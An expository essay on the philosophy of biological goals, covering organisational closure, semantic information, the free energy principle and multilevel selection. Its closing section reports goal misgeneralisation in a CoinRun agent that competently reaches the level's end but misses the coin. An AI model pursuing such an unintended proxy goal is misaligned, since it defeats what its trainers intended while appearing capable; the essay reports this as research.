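Its defenders have given different answers. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, accept that flames and hurricanes have what they call organisational closure. They also argue that such closure is a basis for teleology, so a flame seems to have a minimal goal. But a flame has no parts with functions, because all its reactions contribute to a single pattern, whereas a cell produces distinct structures, such as membranes and enzymes, that contribute in different ways.

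The 2015 definition is stricter. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) reports that candles, tornadoes and the water cycle have a closure of processes but not necessarily of constraints. In the water cycle, rain becomes rivers, rivers flow into seas, and seas evaporate into clouds. Each stage turns into the next, whereas a constraint guides a process and remains intact. Montévil and Mossio exclude the cycle for this reason, and add that outside conditions such as the sun and the ground are enough to explain it. Yet water vapour, rain, rivers and seas satisfy both of CLEA's conditions, because the cycle produces nothing new and replaces everything it uses.

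The candle is harder to classify. The flame's heat passes into the wax, so the heat is not a constraint on melting. The wick is a constraint, but the flame burns it instead of repairing it. The air current is a better candidate, since the flame produces it and it keeps its shape as oxygen molecules pass through. But closure requires at least two constraints that maintain each other, and a second is hard to find in a flame. Mossio and Bich call such cases controversial and leave the question to future research.

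CLEA has given conflicting answers about which organisations are goal-directed. Its account of the research says that only resilient ones are, and excludes convection cells because a small drop in the temperature difference can destroy them. *The Origins of Goal-directedness (ORIGO)*, CLEA's summary of the same project, says that all organisations are directed at self-maintenance from the moment they exist. If resilience is the test, goal-directedness comes in degrees, and a hurricane that survives for weeks has more of it than a bacterium that dies after a slight change in acidity.

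The definition by constraints is a better criterion because it depends on how a system persists rather than how long. But it may include more systems than its defenders want. Mossio and Bich think that closure outside biology is very unlikely, and that any chemical system with closure would be at least borderline alive. Yet two catalysts that directly produce each other meet the formal definition of closure. Anyone who doubts that two such molecules have a goal needs a further condition, such as Nagel's independent mechanism of correction.

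### Why continuing should count as success

Even if a system maintains itself in this sense, an account of goals must still show that continuing to exist is a success for the system and not merely something that happens. Mossio and colleagues argue that a self-maintaining system must behave in certain ways or cease to exist, so its conditions of existence are the standard for its activity. An enzyme that no longer helps maintain the membrane fails by the cell's own standard.

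One objection is that everything has conditions of existence. An ice cube must stay below 0°C or it will melt, but an ice cube that melts has not failed at anything. Mossio and colleagues can reply that the ice cube does nothing to stay cold, whereas a cell's existence depends on the effects of its own activity. This is a real difference, and it gives biologists a standard that is independent of their own interests, which a goal set by a designer or chosen by an observer for convenience does not.

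But the reply does not show why the standard should have any authority. In the imaginary cell, the food-only state and the living state both persist, and nothing in the equations makes one better than the other. Calling the enzyme's disappearance a failure assumes that the living state is better. Self-maintenance also occurs in things that harm the systems they belong to. Each attack in a panic disorder can make a person more anxious, which makes another attack more likely, but nobody considers the disorder's persistence a success for the person. Defenders can say that the standard belongs to the whole organism, of which the disorder is only a part. They then need a reason to choose the organism, and Montévil and Mossio give one by assigning closure to the largest set of mutually dependent constraints in the available description.

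Closure explains a part's presence by the fact that earlier parts of the same kind helped keep the system going. It also provides a standard for calling the part's effects helpful or harmful, namely whether they help the system continue. It does not show that continuing matters to the system, and a cell with no feelings may have a goal only in this limited sense.

### Goals that shorten life

Many organisms do things that shorten their own lives. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upriver, spawn and die. If a salmon's goal is its own continued existence, spawning looks like a malfunction, yet salmon pursue it more persistently than any other outcome.

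One reply is to choose a larger system. In 2011, Saborido, Mossio and Moreno argued that reproduction maintains an organisation that includes both parents and offspring. On this view, spawning helps maintain something that outlasts the individual fish. But this fits poorly with the later definition of closure, which requires that a closed system not split into closed sets. Young salmon depend on their parents, but the parents do not depend on the young to survive. The constraints in a parent therefore form one closed set and those in a young fish form another, so the two together do not meet the definition.

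Mossio and Bich contrast two views of which system has the goal. Evolutionary accounts implicitly treat the lineage, the series of ancestors and descendants, as the system with the goal. Its traits exist because of what earlier copies of those traits did. The organisational account instead assigns the goal to the individual, whose parts exist because of what the individual is doing now. This explains why a salmon breathes and feeds at sea, but not why it later stops feeding and heads upriver. Evolutionary accounts easily explain that change, but they make reproduction the basic goal and survival only a means.

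Heylighen's group and Mossio and Bich nevertheless agree that evolution presupposes self-maintenance. Heylighen's group says that evolution explains how living things acquired subordinate goals and became better at surviving, but not why they pursued survival in the first place. Mossio and Bich similarly say that natural selection requires individuals that can already survive and reproduce.

Selection needs things that last long enough to leave copies, but this does not show that those things already had a goal, since simple molecules might copy themselves without repairing anything. Selection also does more than refine the goal of survival. In salmon, it has produced behaviour that sacrifices survival to reproduction. Self-maintenance could therefore have come first historically without being the source of every later goal.

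### Molecular assemblies before selection

In *Causal Architecture Dynamics Prior to Arrival of Self-replicators*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) ask what happens before there is anything for selection to act on. They use an established model of early chemistry in which molecules of 100 types join and leave an assembly at random. Molecules already in the assembly speed up these changes by randomly drawn amounts, most of them small and a few large. An assembly starts with 40 molecules and splits when it reaches 80. Each molecule is equally likely to go to either half, and the simulation follows one half after each split, for 100 generations.

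Some assemblies settle into a mixture of molecules that recurs after each split. Pigozzi and Levin call this self-replication, although it involves no genes. The new assemblies inherit the mixture itself, which attracts more of the molecules that make it up.

They measured causal emergence with Φʳ, which, like synergy, is meant to capture information about the assembly's future that the whole carries beyond its parts. A full calculation was impractical with 100 types, so they divided the types into the two groups that shared the least information and calculated Φʳ for those.

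Across 100 simulated assemblies, Φʳ showed no overall trend, but it spiked in most runs. In 73 runs it correlated positively with whether the assembly was replicating, and 54 of those correlations were statistically significant. In 57 runs Φʳ was significantly higher during replication than at other times.

Pigozzi and Levin also trained a neural network to use Φʳ from the first quarter of a run to predict replication in the remaining three quarters. It did better than networks trained on the assembly's composition, on changes in composition or on the flow of molecules, and better than always guessing the more common state. This suggests that early Φʳ is useful for predicting later replication, although successful prediction does not show that Φʳ causes replication.

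To test for causation, they intervened after every split. They tried every possible addition or removal of a molecule and made the change that raised Φʳ most. In a second set of runs they made the change that lowered it most, and the original runs served as the control. The averages were:

| Outcome | Φʳ raised | No intervention | Φʳ lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of replicators, in steps | 874 ± 233 | 716 ± 198 | 559 ± 99 |
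| Share of steps spent replicating | 88 ± 3% | 88 ± 3% | 80 ± 3% |
| Consistency from step to step | 0.52 ± 0.04 | 0.38 ± 0.06 | 0.42 ± 0.04 |
| Time to the first replicator | 36 ± 26% | 37 ± 27% | 40 ± 28% |

Raising Φʳ made replicators last about 22 per cent longer, and lowering it shortened their lifetimes by about as much. Raising it also made replication more consistent but did not significantly change the overall share of time spent replicating. However, that share rose over the generations in these runs and ended higher than in the control.

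Pigozzi and Levin claim more than these figures support in two places. They write in their discussion that raising Φʳ made replication more likely than in the original runs, but the overall probability was 88 per cent in both. They also report that lowering Φʳ significantly worsened all four outcomes, but average consistency was higher than in the control (0.42 against 0.38), and the delay before the first replicator differed by only 3 points, with a spread of about 28. They define that delay as a number of steps but report it as a percentage, without saying of what.

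A form of Baumgartner's difficulty also limits the interventions. Changing Φʳ requires changing the mixture of molecules, and the change that raises Φʳ most may also make the mixture more stable for some other reason. Comparing the runs with raised and lowered Φʳ helps, since both involved an intervention after every split. A control with random additions and removals would show how much disturbance alone matters.

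Astonishing Labs funded the research through an agreement with Tufts University. Levin co-founded and owns shares in the company, which has certain rights to related inventions. Two Templeton foundations also supported the work. Pigozzi and Levin declare these interests and say they will release their code on publication.

Even if other researchers confirm the effect on lifetimes, it would not explain why a replicator preserves one mixture instead of another. In each run, the random strengths with which the molecules affect one another largely determine which mixture recurs. With different strengths, the assembly could preserve a different mixture just as persistently, and Φʳ could be just as high.

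## Goals inferred from survival and persistence

To show that a real cell has closure of constraints, biologists need to know in detail which parts build which others. Two programmes start from statistics instead. One measures how much a system's information about its surroundings helps it survive, and the other starts from the states the system usually occupies.

### Information that a system needs

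In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) call any statistical correlation between a system and its environment syntactic information. They define semantic information as the part of this information that the system needs to continue existing. A stone's temperature, for example, carries syntactic information about the weather, but this information isn't semantic because it makes no difference to how long the stone lasts.

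To measure it, an investigator chooses a system, an environment, a timescale, a starting distribution and a viability function V, which scores how far the system still exists at the end. The investigator then scrambles the initial correlations between system and environment, leaves everything else as it was, and lets the two run again. The value of the information is the difference in the final score:

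ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

Rocks swapped between fields are just as intact a year later, so the value of information for them is close to zero. Hurricanes swapped over the summer Caribbean also do about as well an hour later, because each still has warm water below it and cool air above. But birds that have hidden food and remember where are more likely to die if moved to a random forest. By the same reasoning, a candle flame loses nothing by moving to another candle, so this test separates flames from foraging animals more clearly than self-maintenance does. The value can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better if that information were scrambled.

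Partial scrambling shows how much of the information matters. The investigator groups states of the environment so that the system can no longer distinguish states within a group. The amount of semantic information is the least information that can remain without changing V.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert work this out for a forager in a row of five locations. The food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the forager starts in the middle, at location 3, with exact information about where it is. That is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The forager moves towards the food and eats it once it is at most one location away. If the food is at 2, 3 or 4, the forager can eat at once, so it need not tell these three apart. It does need to tell 1 from 5, or it would go the wrong way half the time. Three groups with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5 remain, which gives

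2 × 0.2 log₂ 5 + 0.6 log₂(5/3) = 1.37 bits.

About 59 per cent of the forager's information is therefore semantic.

Their main measure of viability, V, is the negative of the system's final entropy, Σ p log₂ p over its possible states. They reason that an organism can stay alive in only a tiny fraction of the arrangements its atoms could take, so it must keep its entropy low. In the model, a forager that starves enters a high-entropy state. Scrambling all 2.32 bits of information lowers the forager's viability by about 22.1 bits, or 9.5 bits for each bit lost.

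### A forager with a noisy sensor

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the method to a more realistic forager. It moves at constant speed across a square plain where food appears at random and decays. It burns fuel steadily and dies when its tank is empty. When food comes within range of its sensor, it turns towards the food and keeps going that way until it collects something. The sensor's range is 4 times the forager's reach, and the square is 100 times as wide as that reach. The square holds about 1,000 items of food, each worth a tenth of a tank. V is the forager's expected lifetime.

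The researchers scrambled the sensor by adding a random error of up to 180° × η either way to the direction it reported. A detection then carries log₂(1/η) bits about where the food is. That is 2 bits if the error is at most 45°, and none if η is 1 and the forager turns at random. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels, starting each forager with half its maximum energy.

Moderate noise made almost no difference to lifetimes. A forager that aims slightly wrong still passes close enough to collect the food, although it travels a little further. It begins to miss food at the edge of the sensor's range when its aiming error θ exceeds about 14.5°, the angle at which 4 sin θ = 1. This corresponds to an η of 0.08, or 3.6 bits per detection. With less information than that, lifetimes fell steeply. Foragers with good sensors lived on average about 15 times as long as a full tank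 lasts. According to the researchers' formula, a forager that turns at random lives only about 0.83 times as long as a full tank lasts at the speed used for the main results.

Sowinski and colleagues call 3.6 bits the semantic threshold. It depends on the ratio of reach to sensor range, but not on speed or fuel consumption. With a reach of 2 units instead of 1, the forager would need only 2.6 bits. The threshold was the same for three other search patterns, including random wandering.

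The simulation shows how much precision a sensor needs, and a biologist could test the same thing in a real animal by impairing one of its senses. However, the simulation does not explain why the forager seeks food. The forager turns towards food because the programmers wrote that rule. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also tried a version of their own forager that moves away from food, and its information had negative value.

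### Who chose survival

Kolchinsky and Wolpert state that the scientist analysing the system chooses the viability function. Sowinski and colleagues, who include Kolchinsky, instead call viability "endogenously defined", meaning it comes from the system itself. Both descriptions are partly right. The forager's movements and the food supply determine when its tank runs dry, but the researchers chose to count an empty tank as death and a long life as success.

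If an investigator scored the same foragers by how soon they died, the curve of viability against information would turn upside down, but the threshold would still be at 3.6 bits. V and −V give the same amount of semantic information because the definition depends only on how much information one can scramble without changing the score. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that this amount includes bits that do harm. Only the sign of ΔV distinguishes a system that uses information to survive from one that uses it to destroy itself, and someone has to decide which sign counts as success.

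Using negative entropy as the score also makes it impossible to identify a thermostat's set point. A room kept near 20°C has the same entropy as one kept near 17°C if the temperature varies equally in both. Kolchinsky and Wolpert make a similar point about identity, noting that a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy. They suggest other scores, such as the probability of remaining in a set of viable states, but an investigator must then specify the set.

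The argument for using viability as the score is that it applies to any physical system, and that a system must nearly always exist to achieve anything else. This makes survival a reasonable default, but a precondition for pursuing a goal need not be the goal itself. For example, a salmon swims upriver to spawn and die. Its knowledge of the route does not help it live longer, so this information has no positive value when survival is the score.

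They also hope that one can derive viability from a system's attractors instead of choosing it. But death is usually an attractor too, since a forager with an empty tank never moves again. As with the imaginary cell, the dynamics do not determine which state is better.

### From usual states to preferred states

The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed, begins with the boundary between a system and its surroundings. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the two statistically. For anyone who knows the state of the blanket, the inside gives no further information about the outside:

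p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

A cell's membrane is the usual example of a Markov blanket. The theory divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside influences the inside, and active states, through which the inside influences the outside.

The next ingredient is the steady-state distribution, which gives the long-run probability of finding the system in each state. The surprisal of a state is −log p, so rare states have high surprisal. A fish is nearly always in water, so being on land has high surprisal for a fish. An organism cannot calculate the surprisal of its sensations directly, because that would require complete knowledge of what causes them. It can instead reduce a quantity that is never smaller, the variational free energy:

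F = −log p(b) + D(q‖p(outside | b))

Here b is the state of the blanket, q is the probability distribution the inside encodes over outside states, and D measures how far q is from the correct distribution given b.

*Carving teleology at its joints* (Beni and Friston, 2024) gives the example of an organism that is too warm. Suppose its sensation has probability 1/8, a surprisal of 3 bits. Given the sensation, the sun is out with probability 0.8, but the organism's internal state encodes even odds, so D is 0.32 bits and F is 3.32 bits. If the internal state changes to encode the correct odds, F falls to 3 bits, which corresponds to perception. If the organism moves into the shade, where its sensation has probability 1/2, F can fall to 1 bit. Friston and his colleagues call the combination of perception and action "active inference".

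The step to preferences comes from an equation for the system's average motion f at a state z:

f(z) = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ(z)

ℑ is the surprisal, ∇ℑ is the direction in which it rises fastest, and Γ is the strength of the noise. The term with Γ moves the system towards less surprising states, and the term with Q moves it among equally surprising ones. A system that is usually in certain states therefore tends to return to them after a disturbance, as if it preferred them.

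### A bead on a spring

A microscopic bead in a fluid, tied to a fixed point by a spring, fits this equation perfectly. Water molecules knock it about at random while the spring pulls it back:

dx/dt = −kx + noise

In the long run, the bead's displacement x from its resting point follows a bell curve with variance Γ/k. The surprisal is kx²/2Γ plus a constant, and its slope is kx/Γ. Multiplying the slope by −Γ gives −kx, the pull of the spring. If k and Γ are both 1, with distances in micrometres and times in seconds, the bead is about 7.4 times less likely to be near a point 2 micrometres to one side than near its resting point. From that point it drifts back at 2 micrometres per second on average, as if it preferred its resting point.

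The match is exact because the surprisal comes from the spring's pull. If someone moves the fixed point, the bead's apparent preference moves with it. If the random knocks become twice as strong, the difference in surprisal between the two positions halves, although the spring pulls as before. The steady-state distribution summarises the effects of the spring and the fluid on the bead, so it cannot also explain those effects.

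Three beads in a row can have an inside and a blanket, which a single bead lacks. Each bead has its own spring to a fixed point, further springs of the same strength link neighbours, and the middle bead serves as the blanket. If the middle bead is 4 units from its resting point, the most likely displacement of each outer bead is 2 units. The position of one end bead is then, on average, a good estimate of the other's. In the theory's terms, one end encodes a belief about the other, although only springs connect them.

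In *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami argue that a theory of purpose should make the presence of a goal measurably different from its absence. Saying that the bead prefers its resting point fails this test because it doesn't change any prediction about how the bead moves. A thermostat does better because, unlike the bead, it has a link between error and correction that one can cut.

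### Cooling tea and people who drink it

Beni and Friston accept that simple physical systems are goal-directed in a minimal sense. A hot cup of tea approaches the temperature of the room, and one can describe its cooling as a reduction of free energy. They reserve a fuller kind of agency for systems with models of what would happen if they acted differently. Such a system can reduce not only its present free energy but also the free energy it expects in the future:

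expected free energy = expected cost − expected information gain

Someone about to drink the tea risks the surprising sensation of a scalded tongue. A careful sip may be worth a small risk because it reveals the temperature. Unlike the cup, the drinker can also compare drinking the tea now with adding milk first.

Friston and his colleagues call a system of this kind a "strange" particle. Its actions do not directly influence its internal states, so it has to infer its actions from their consequences. Beni and Friston say that the weather and natural selection lack this fuller agency, and they apparently think the same of single cells. The bead and the cooling tea are therefore not counterexamples to their account of planning.

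The distinction separates planning from simpler behaviour, but it doesn't explain where the planner's preferences come from. Unwelcome outcomes are again defined by surprisal, as those that the agent's model makes improbable. People with chronic pain may spend most of their days in pain and expect to be in pain tomorrow, yet they don't want it. A defender can say that the relevant probabilities describe how the person's body is meant to be, not how it usually is. But then the preference no longer comes from the record of usual states, and something else has to explain what is in the model.

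### Disputes about the derivation

Critics have also questioned whether the mathematics applies to living things. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) challenged parts of the original argument. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) tested the theory's assumptions on noisy, weakly coupled linear systems, the simplest class in which it should work.

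Their first main finding was that a physical boundary need not be a Markov blanket. The three beads have a blanket because neighbours pull on each other equally. Sensing is often closer to one-way influence, in which an outside event y affects a sensor b and the sensor affects an internal state x:

dy/dt = −y + noise

db/dt = −b + y + noise

dx/dt = −x + b + noise

y and x are connected only through b. Yet if the three noises are equally strong, y and x still have a correlation of about −0.04 once b is known, and the blanket condition requires it to be zero. The correlation remains because the internal state retains traces of earlier sensor readings, which contain information about y that the present reading lacks. Aguilera and colleagues conclude that the theory's conditions hold only for a narrow range of systems, which lack the asymmetries between perception and action that are normal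 in living things.

Their second objection is that the derivation confuses the average rate of change with the rate of change of the average, although the first does not determine the second. In the row of three beads, suppose again that the middle bead is 4 units out and each end bead is, on average, 2 units out. The forces on an end bead then balance, so its average rate of change is 0. But the middle bead is on average returning at 8 units per second, and the most likely position of an end bead is always half that of the middle bead, so that position is moving at 4 units per second.

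Friston and his colleagues also offer a weaker reading, in which a system acts on average as if it were making inferences. Aguilera and colleagues reply that this reveals little about any particular system. Organisms in a population may maximise their fitness on average, but one cannot predict from this what a single organism will do next, because that depends on its own history.

Defenders conceded part of this criticism. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept that earlier papers were ambiguous about how the most likely state moves, but argue that the critics misunderstood surprisal and free energy, particularly where their minima lie. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, finds the derivations he discusses largely correct, but agrees that the theory's state-based version is inappropriate for certain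 simple systems. He conjectures that a version based on paths through time would restore the theory's explanatory power.

*Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) proposes a link between the theory and integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. Maximum caliber is a method for assigning probabilities to whole paths. Paths include a system's history, so they could help with the second objection. They do not help with the bead, because its most likely path from 2 micrometres out leads straight back to its resting point.

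### Influence across a boundary

Semantic information concerns the influence of an environment on a system alongside it. Food affects the forager's sensor, which affects the forager's direction. Viability is a property of the whole forager, but the calculation uses it only as a score, not as a cause. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest extending the method to information that parts of a system have about one another, as in the regulation of body temperature. That would still measure the influence of some parts on others, not of the whole on its parts.

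The free energy principle comes closer to top-down causation, because blankets can be nested, as cells are within an organ and organs within a body. Beni and Friston say that higher levels change more slowly and exert top-down influence on their components by shaping the options open to them. This resembles Haken's slow variables, and the same objection applies, because the higher level consists of the parts. For instance, the steady-state distribution describes all three beads together, but an end bead moves only because its springs and the surrounding fluid push and pull on it.

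## Selection and training as sources of goals

A chemist could describe every protein in a termite's jaw without explaining why the jaw is so good at gnawing wood. In Campbell's example, genes direct the making of the proteins that form the jaw, but this doesn't explain why the termite carries those genes and not one of the countless other possible sets. Campbell's answer was natural selection. Termites with better jaws left more descendants, so the conditions in which whole termites lived and died affected which genes later termites carried.

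An explanation of soldier termites' jaws has to include the colony. In many species the jaws are so specialised for fighting that workers have to feed the soldiers. Soldiers do not reproduce, so each soldier inherits its jaws from a king and queen rather than from earlier soldiers. That king and queen came from colonies that survived partly because soldiers defended them.

Principia Cybernetica Web gives a possible history of such castes in insects, such as ants, whose males hatch from unfertilised eggs. At first every daughter could gather food and care for the young. Each could gain by breeding, but also by keeping her sisters sterile, for instance by spreading the queen's fertility-suppressing chemical among them or eating their eggs. Once the workers were reliably sterile, they hardly competed genetically with one another. Selection between colonies could then produce a division of labour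 that included soldiers.

### What a trait was selected for

Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the selected-effects view, which holds that a trait's purpose is the effect that made natural selection favour it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, so only pumping is the heart's purpose. A heart that has stopped still has that purpose, which is why we can call it defective. Auletta and colleagues took as given a goal relative to which two biochemical operations are equivalent, and the selected-effects view could supply that goal.

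The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that selection can distinguish a useful trait from one that merely accompanies it. Suppose the substance that hardens a termite's jaw also darkens it. The termites with hard jaws are then the same ones that have dark jaws, so both traits go with the same number of descendants. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) reports Fodor's argument that selection for one trait and not the other would require either an agent who consciously chooses or laws about the relative fitness of traits.

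Sober rejects Fodor's conclusion, and the interventionist test for causes suggests why. Bleaching the termites' jaws would not affect how well they gnaw, but softening the jaws without changing their colour would leave the termites hungry. Hardness therefore made the difference to survival, whether or not any agent chose it or any general law connects it with fitness.

A trait's purpose can still differ from what the organism pursues. Selection favoured the receptors of *E. coli* because they led earlier cells to food, yet the bacterium swims just as persistently up gradients of some chemicals that resemble its nutrients but that it cannot use. If atoms happened to come together into an exact copy of a bacterium, the copy would swim towards sugar too. It would pursue that goal because of how it works now, but its receptors would have no purpose in the selected-effects sense, which depends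 on a history of selection.

### Altruists in two groups

If selection acts on colonies as well as on individual insects, biologists need a way to separate the two effects. Okasha (2012), in *Emergence, Hierarchy, and Top-Down Causation in Evolutionary Biology*, describes a method that George Price developed in the 1970s. It splits the total evolutionary change into one component for selection between groups and another for selection among the individuals within each group. For groups of equal size whose members pass on their traits exactly, the change in the overall share of a trait is

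Δp̄ = [Cov(W, p) + E(Cov(w, z))] / w̄

Here z is 1 for an individual with the trait and 0 otherwise, w is the individual's number of offspring, and w̄ is the average of w over everyone. For each group, p is the share of members with the trait and W is the average number of offspring per member. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to be high together. The first covariance is across groups, while the second is across individuals within a group, and E averages the second over the groups.

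Suppose there are two groups of four individuals, one with three altruists and the other with one. Altruism benefits the whole group, so each individual has 10 + 12p offspring, where p is the fraction of altruists in its group. Altruists have 2 fewer because helping others reduces their own reproduction.

| Group | Offspring per altruist | Offspring per other member | Average | Altruists before | Altruists after |
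|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 17 | 19 | 17.5 | 75% | 72.9% |
| Second | 11 | 13 | 12.5 | 25% | 22% |
| Both | 15.5 | 14.5 | 15 | 50% | 51.7% |

The proportion of altruists falls within each group but rises overall, because the group with more altruists produces more offspring. In the first group, W is 2.5 above average and p is 0.25 above average, and in the second group both are below average by the same amounts. The covariance between groups is therefore 2.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, and dividing by 15 gives a gain of 4.17 percentage points. Within each group the covariance is −2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = −0.375, and dividing by 15 gives a loss of 2.5 points. The net gain is the 1.67 points in the table.

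If the shared benefit were 8p instead of 12p, the two components would cancel. The altruists' share keeps falling within both groups, so altruism can keep spreading only if the groups break up and re-form. Okasha notes that the same balance matters when single cells combine into many-celled organisms, because the cells generally work for the good of the whole only if selection at the higher level outweighs selection among the cells.

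### Whether the group is a cause

A group's traits can covary with its fitness even if the group itself affects nothing. Okasha illustrates this with herds of deer, an example from the biologist George Williams. Fast deer escape predators more often than slow ones, and a deer's fitness depends only on its own speed. By chance, some herds contain more fast deer than others. Those herds have more offspring, but only because each fast deer tends to have more offspring than a slow one.

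Price's equation does not show this. Suppose fast deer have 16 offspring each and slow deer have 14, and there are two herds of four, one with three fast deer and the other with one. The share of fast deer rises by 3.33 percentage points, and the equation assigns 0.83 of those points to selection between herds. A quarter of the change thus appears to be group selection, although a deer's herd has no effect on how many offspring it has. Okasha calls such a covariance a cross-level by-product, and warns that the equation may mislead anyone who understands selection causally.

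Swapping the one non-altruist in the first group for a non-altruist from the second leaves the make-up of both groups unchanged, but the newcomer to the first group has 19 offspring instead of 13. Swapping two slow deer between groups doesn't change how many offspring either has. By Woodward's interventionist standard, the share of altruists affects how many offspring a member has, but the share of fast deer does not.

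This also counts against a popular criterion for group selection. Elisabeth Vrba and others have held that only an emergent property of a group, such as the division of labour in an insect colony, can affect the group's fitness, which rules out averages such as a herd's average running speed. Okasha objects that the distinction is hard to make precise and that nobody has explained why averages could not affect fitness. The proportion of altruists in a group is a counterexample, since it is an average and does affect the group's fitness.

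One can also explain the altruists' rise without mentioning selection between groups. Each altruist adds 3 offspring to every member of its group, including itself, and loses 2. It therefore has 1 more than it would if it stopped helping, though still fewer than the non-altruists in its group. Okasha defines altruism as behaviour that lowers the performer's own fitness, so these individuals are altruists only in comparison with the rest of their group. Over both groups, altruists average 15.5 offspring and the others 14.5, and this difference alone gives the rise of 1.67 points. Clarke, in *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality*, reports that many experts now regard multilevel selection and kin selection, which explains altruism by its benefits to relatives, as mathematically equivalent, so that one can calculate the change at any level.

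The equivalence concerns the total. It does not make the deer a case of group selection, because exchanging two slow deer has no effect under either accounting. The altruists' effect on their neighbours can be described as a property of the group or as a set of influences between individuals, and that choice is a matter of bookkeeping.

Okasha also considers the argument that group selection is impossible because a group's members determine all its traits and its fitness, which he compares with Kim's exclusion argument. He replies that this would show only that some lower-level process is responsible, and that process need not be selection. An insect colony's success may depend entirely on what its members do, even though selection among those members did not produce the soldiers' jaws. Biologists want to know whether to treat the colony as an adapted unit, and the exclusion argument does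 not bear on that question. Okasha does not claim to have refuted the argument, and he does not need to, because group selection is downward causation only in Campbell's historical sense and works through a chain of births and deaths that Kim could accept.

### Whether selection explains an individual's traits

Explaining why a trait is common may differ from explaining why a particular individual has it. In *The Units and Levels of Selection*, Okasha describes a standard Darwinian explanation of why zebras became faster: faster zebras escaped more predators, left more offspring and passed on their speed. This explains why the population's average speed increased. On what philosophers call the negative view, selection can explain no more than this. If a choir admits only people who can sing in tune, the auditions explain why everyone in the choir can sing, but not why any particular member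 can. Similarly, on this view, a particular zebra is fast because of its genes and upbringing, and selection merely removed slower zebras.

Martinez (2011) defends a positive view on which natural selection helps to create the traits of organisms, and traces it to Campbell, Neander and the biologists Theodosius Dobzhansky and Francisco Ayala. Martinez attributes this creative ability to downward causation. The best argument for the positive view is that selection is cumulative. Suppose a useful termite jaw requires two mutations, each occurring in one birth in a million, and the first is useful by itself. In a population of a million, the first mutation might begin in a single termite. If it stays rare, each offspring of a carrier has a one-in-a-million chance of also having the second. If selection spreads the first mutation to the whole population, about one termite per generation is born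 with both. Selection therefore makes the complete jaw far more likely to appear, as well as more likely to spread once it exists.

A defender of the negative view can grant all this and still deny that selection explains why this particular termite has the jaw, since that termite inherited one mutation and acquired the other. If it had had different parents, it would arguably have been a different termite. The disagreement is then partly about what makes an individual the same individual, which matters little for the origin of goals. A bacterium climbs a sugar gradient because it inherited its receptors. Selection explains why lineages with those receptors exist, and therefore why bacteria of this kind have the goal.

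Cronin and Walker (2026), in *The Physics of Causation*, also call natural selection a passive filter that removes forms already created. They define selection more broadly, as any process that reduces a set of options to those that persist over time, and argue that it must have operated before life began. Their assembly theory aims to recognise its products without knowing their history. It counts the smallest number of joining steps needed to make an object. If each structure can lead to b others at every step, and N objects spread evenly over all the possibilities, the expected number of copies of one particular object after d steps is

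N / (1 + b)^(d+1).

With 10²³ objects and b = 9, the expected number falls to one after 22 steps. Finding many copies of an object that needs more steps would suggest that something had favoured it. The main example is Taxol, an anticancer drug with 113 atoms in a precise arrangement. A gram of Pacific yew bark contains about 10¹⁶ copies of it.

Real chemistry favours some paths even without living things, so an object on a favoured path could be more common than the formula allows. Cronin and Walker think the bound is still conservative because the number of possible molecules grows much faster than their model assumes. Even if they are right, a high step count is evidence that Taxol has a history of selection, but not of what the tree gained from making it. The broad definition also cannot replace the selected-effects view as an account of purpose. A hard pebble that outlasts soft ones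 on a beach has been "selected" in the broad sense, but its hardness has no purpose.

### How an objective shapes a network

Bickhard and Campbell argue in *Variations in Variation and Selection* that explanation by variation and selection applies far beyond biology, wherever one thing fits another. Training a neural network also uses a standard of success to gradually produce something that meets it.

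A network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The trainers choose an objective, such as a loss L that measures how wrong the outputs are. A training program then changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂weight,

where η sets the size of the step. In reinforcement learning, the agent instead tries actions, and the program adjusts the weights so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. The objective shapes the weights, and the weights produce the behaviour.

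Trying actions at random and reinforcing the successful ones is close to Campbell's blind variation and selective retention. Calculating a slope is less like it, because the program works out which change would help before making it. Training also usually alters one network many times instead of choosing among many networks, so the dispute about individuals hardly arises here. Training explains why this network behaves as it does, just as practice explains why a particular pianist can play a piece.

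A training program computes a number, the loss, from the network's outputs and uses it to overwrite the stored weights. One part of a machine is resetting another, as in the dual-laws model, although this may look like a whole acting on its parts because each weight's change depends on how well the whole network performed. If someone changed the sign of the loss, the same program would train the network just as effectively for the opposite outcome.

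### The coin and the end of the level

A trained agent can acquire a goal that its trainers did not intend. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent that earned high reward in training earns low reward in a new environment but still acts capably, as if it were pursuing a different goal. The definition excludes agents that act incompetently in the new environment.

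The best-known case is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent still competently reached the end of the level but often missed the coin. Reaching the end had always coincided with getting the coin during training, and it seemed to be easier to learn.

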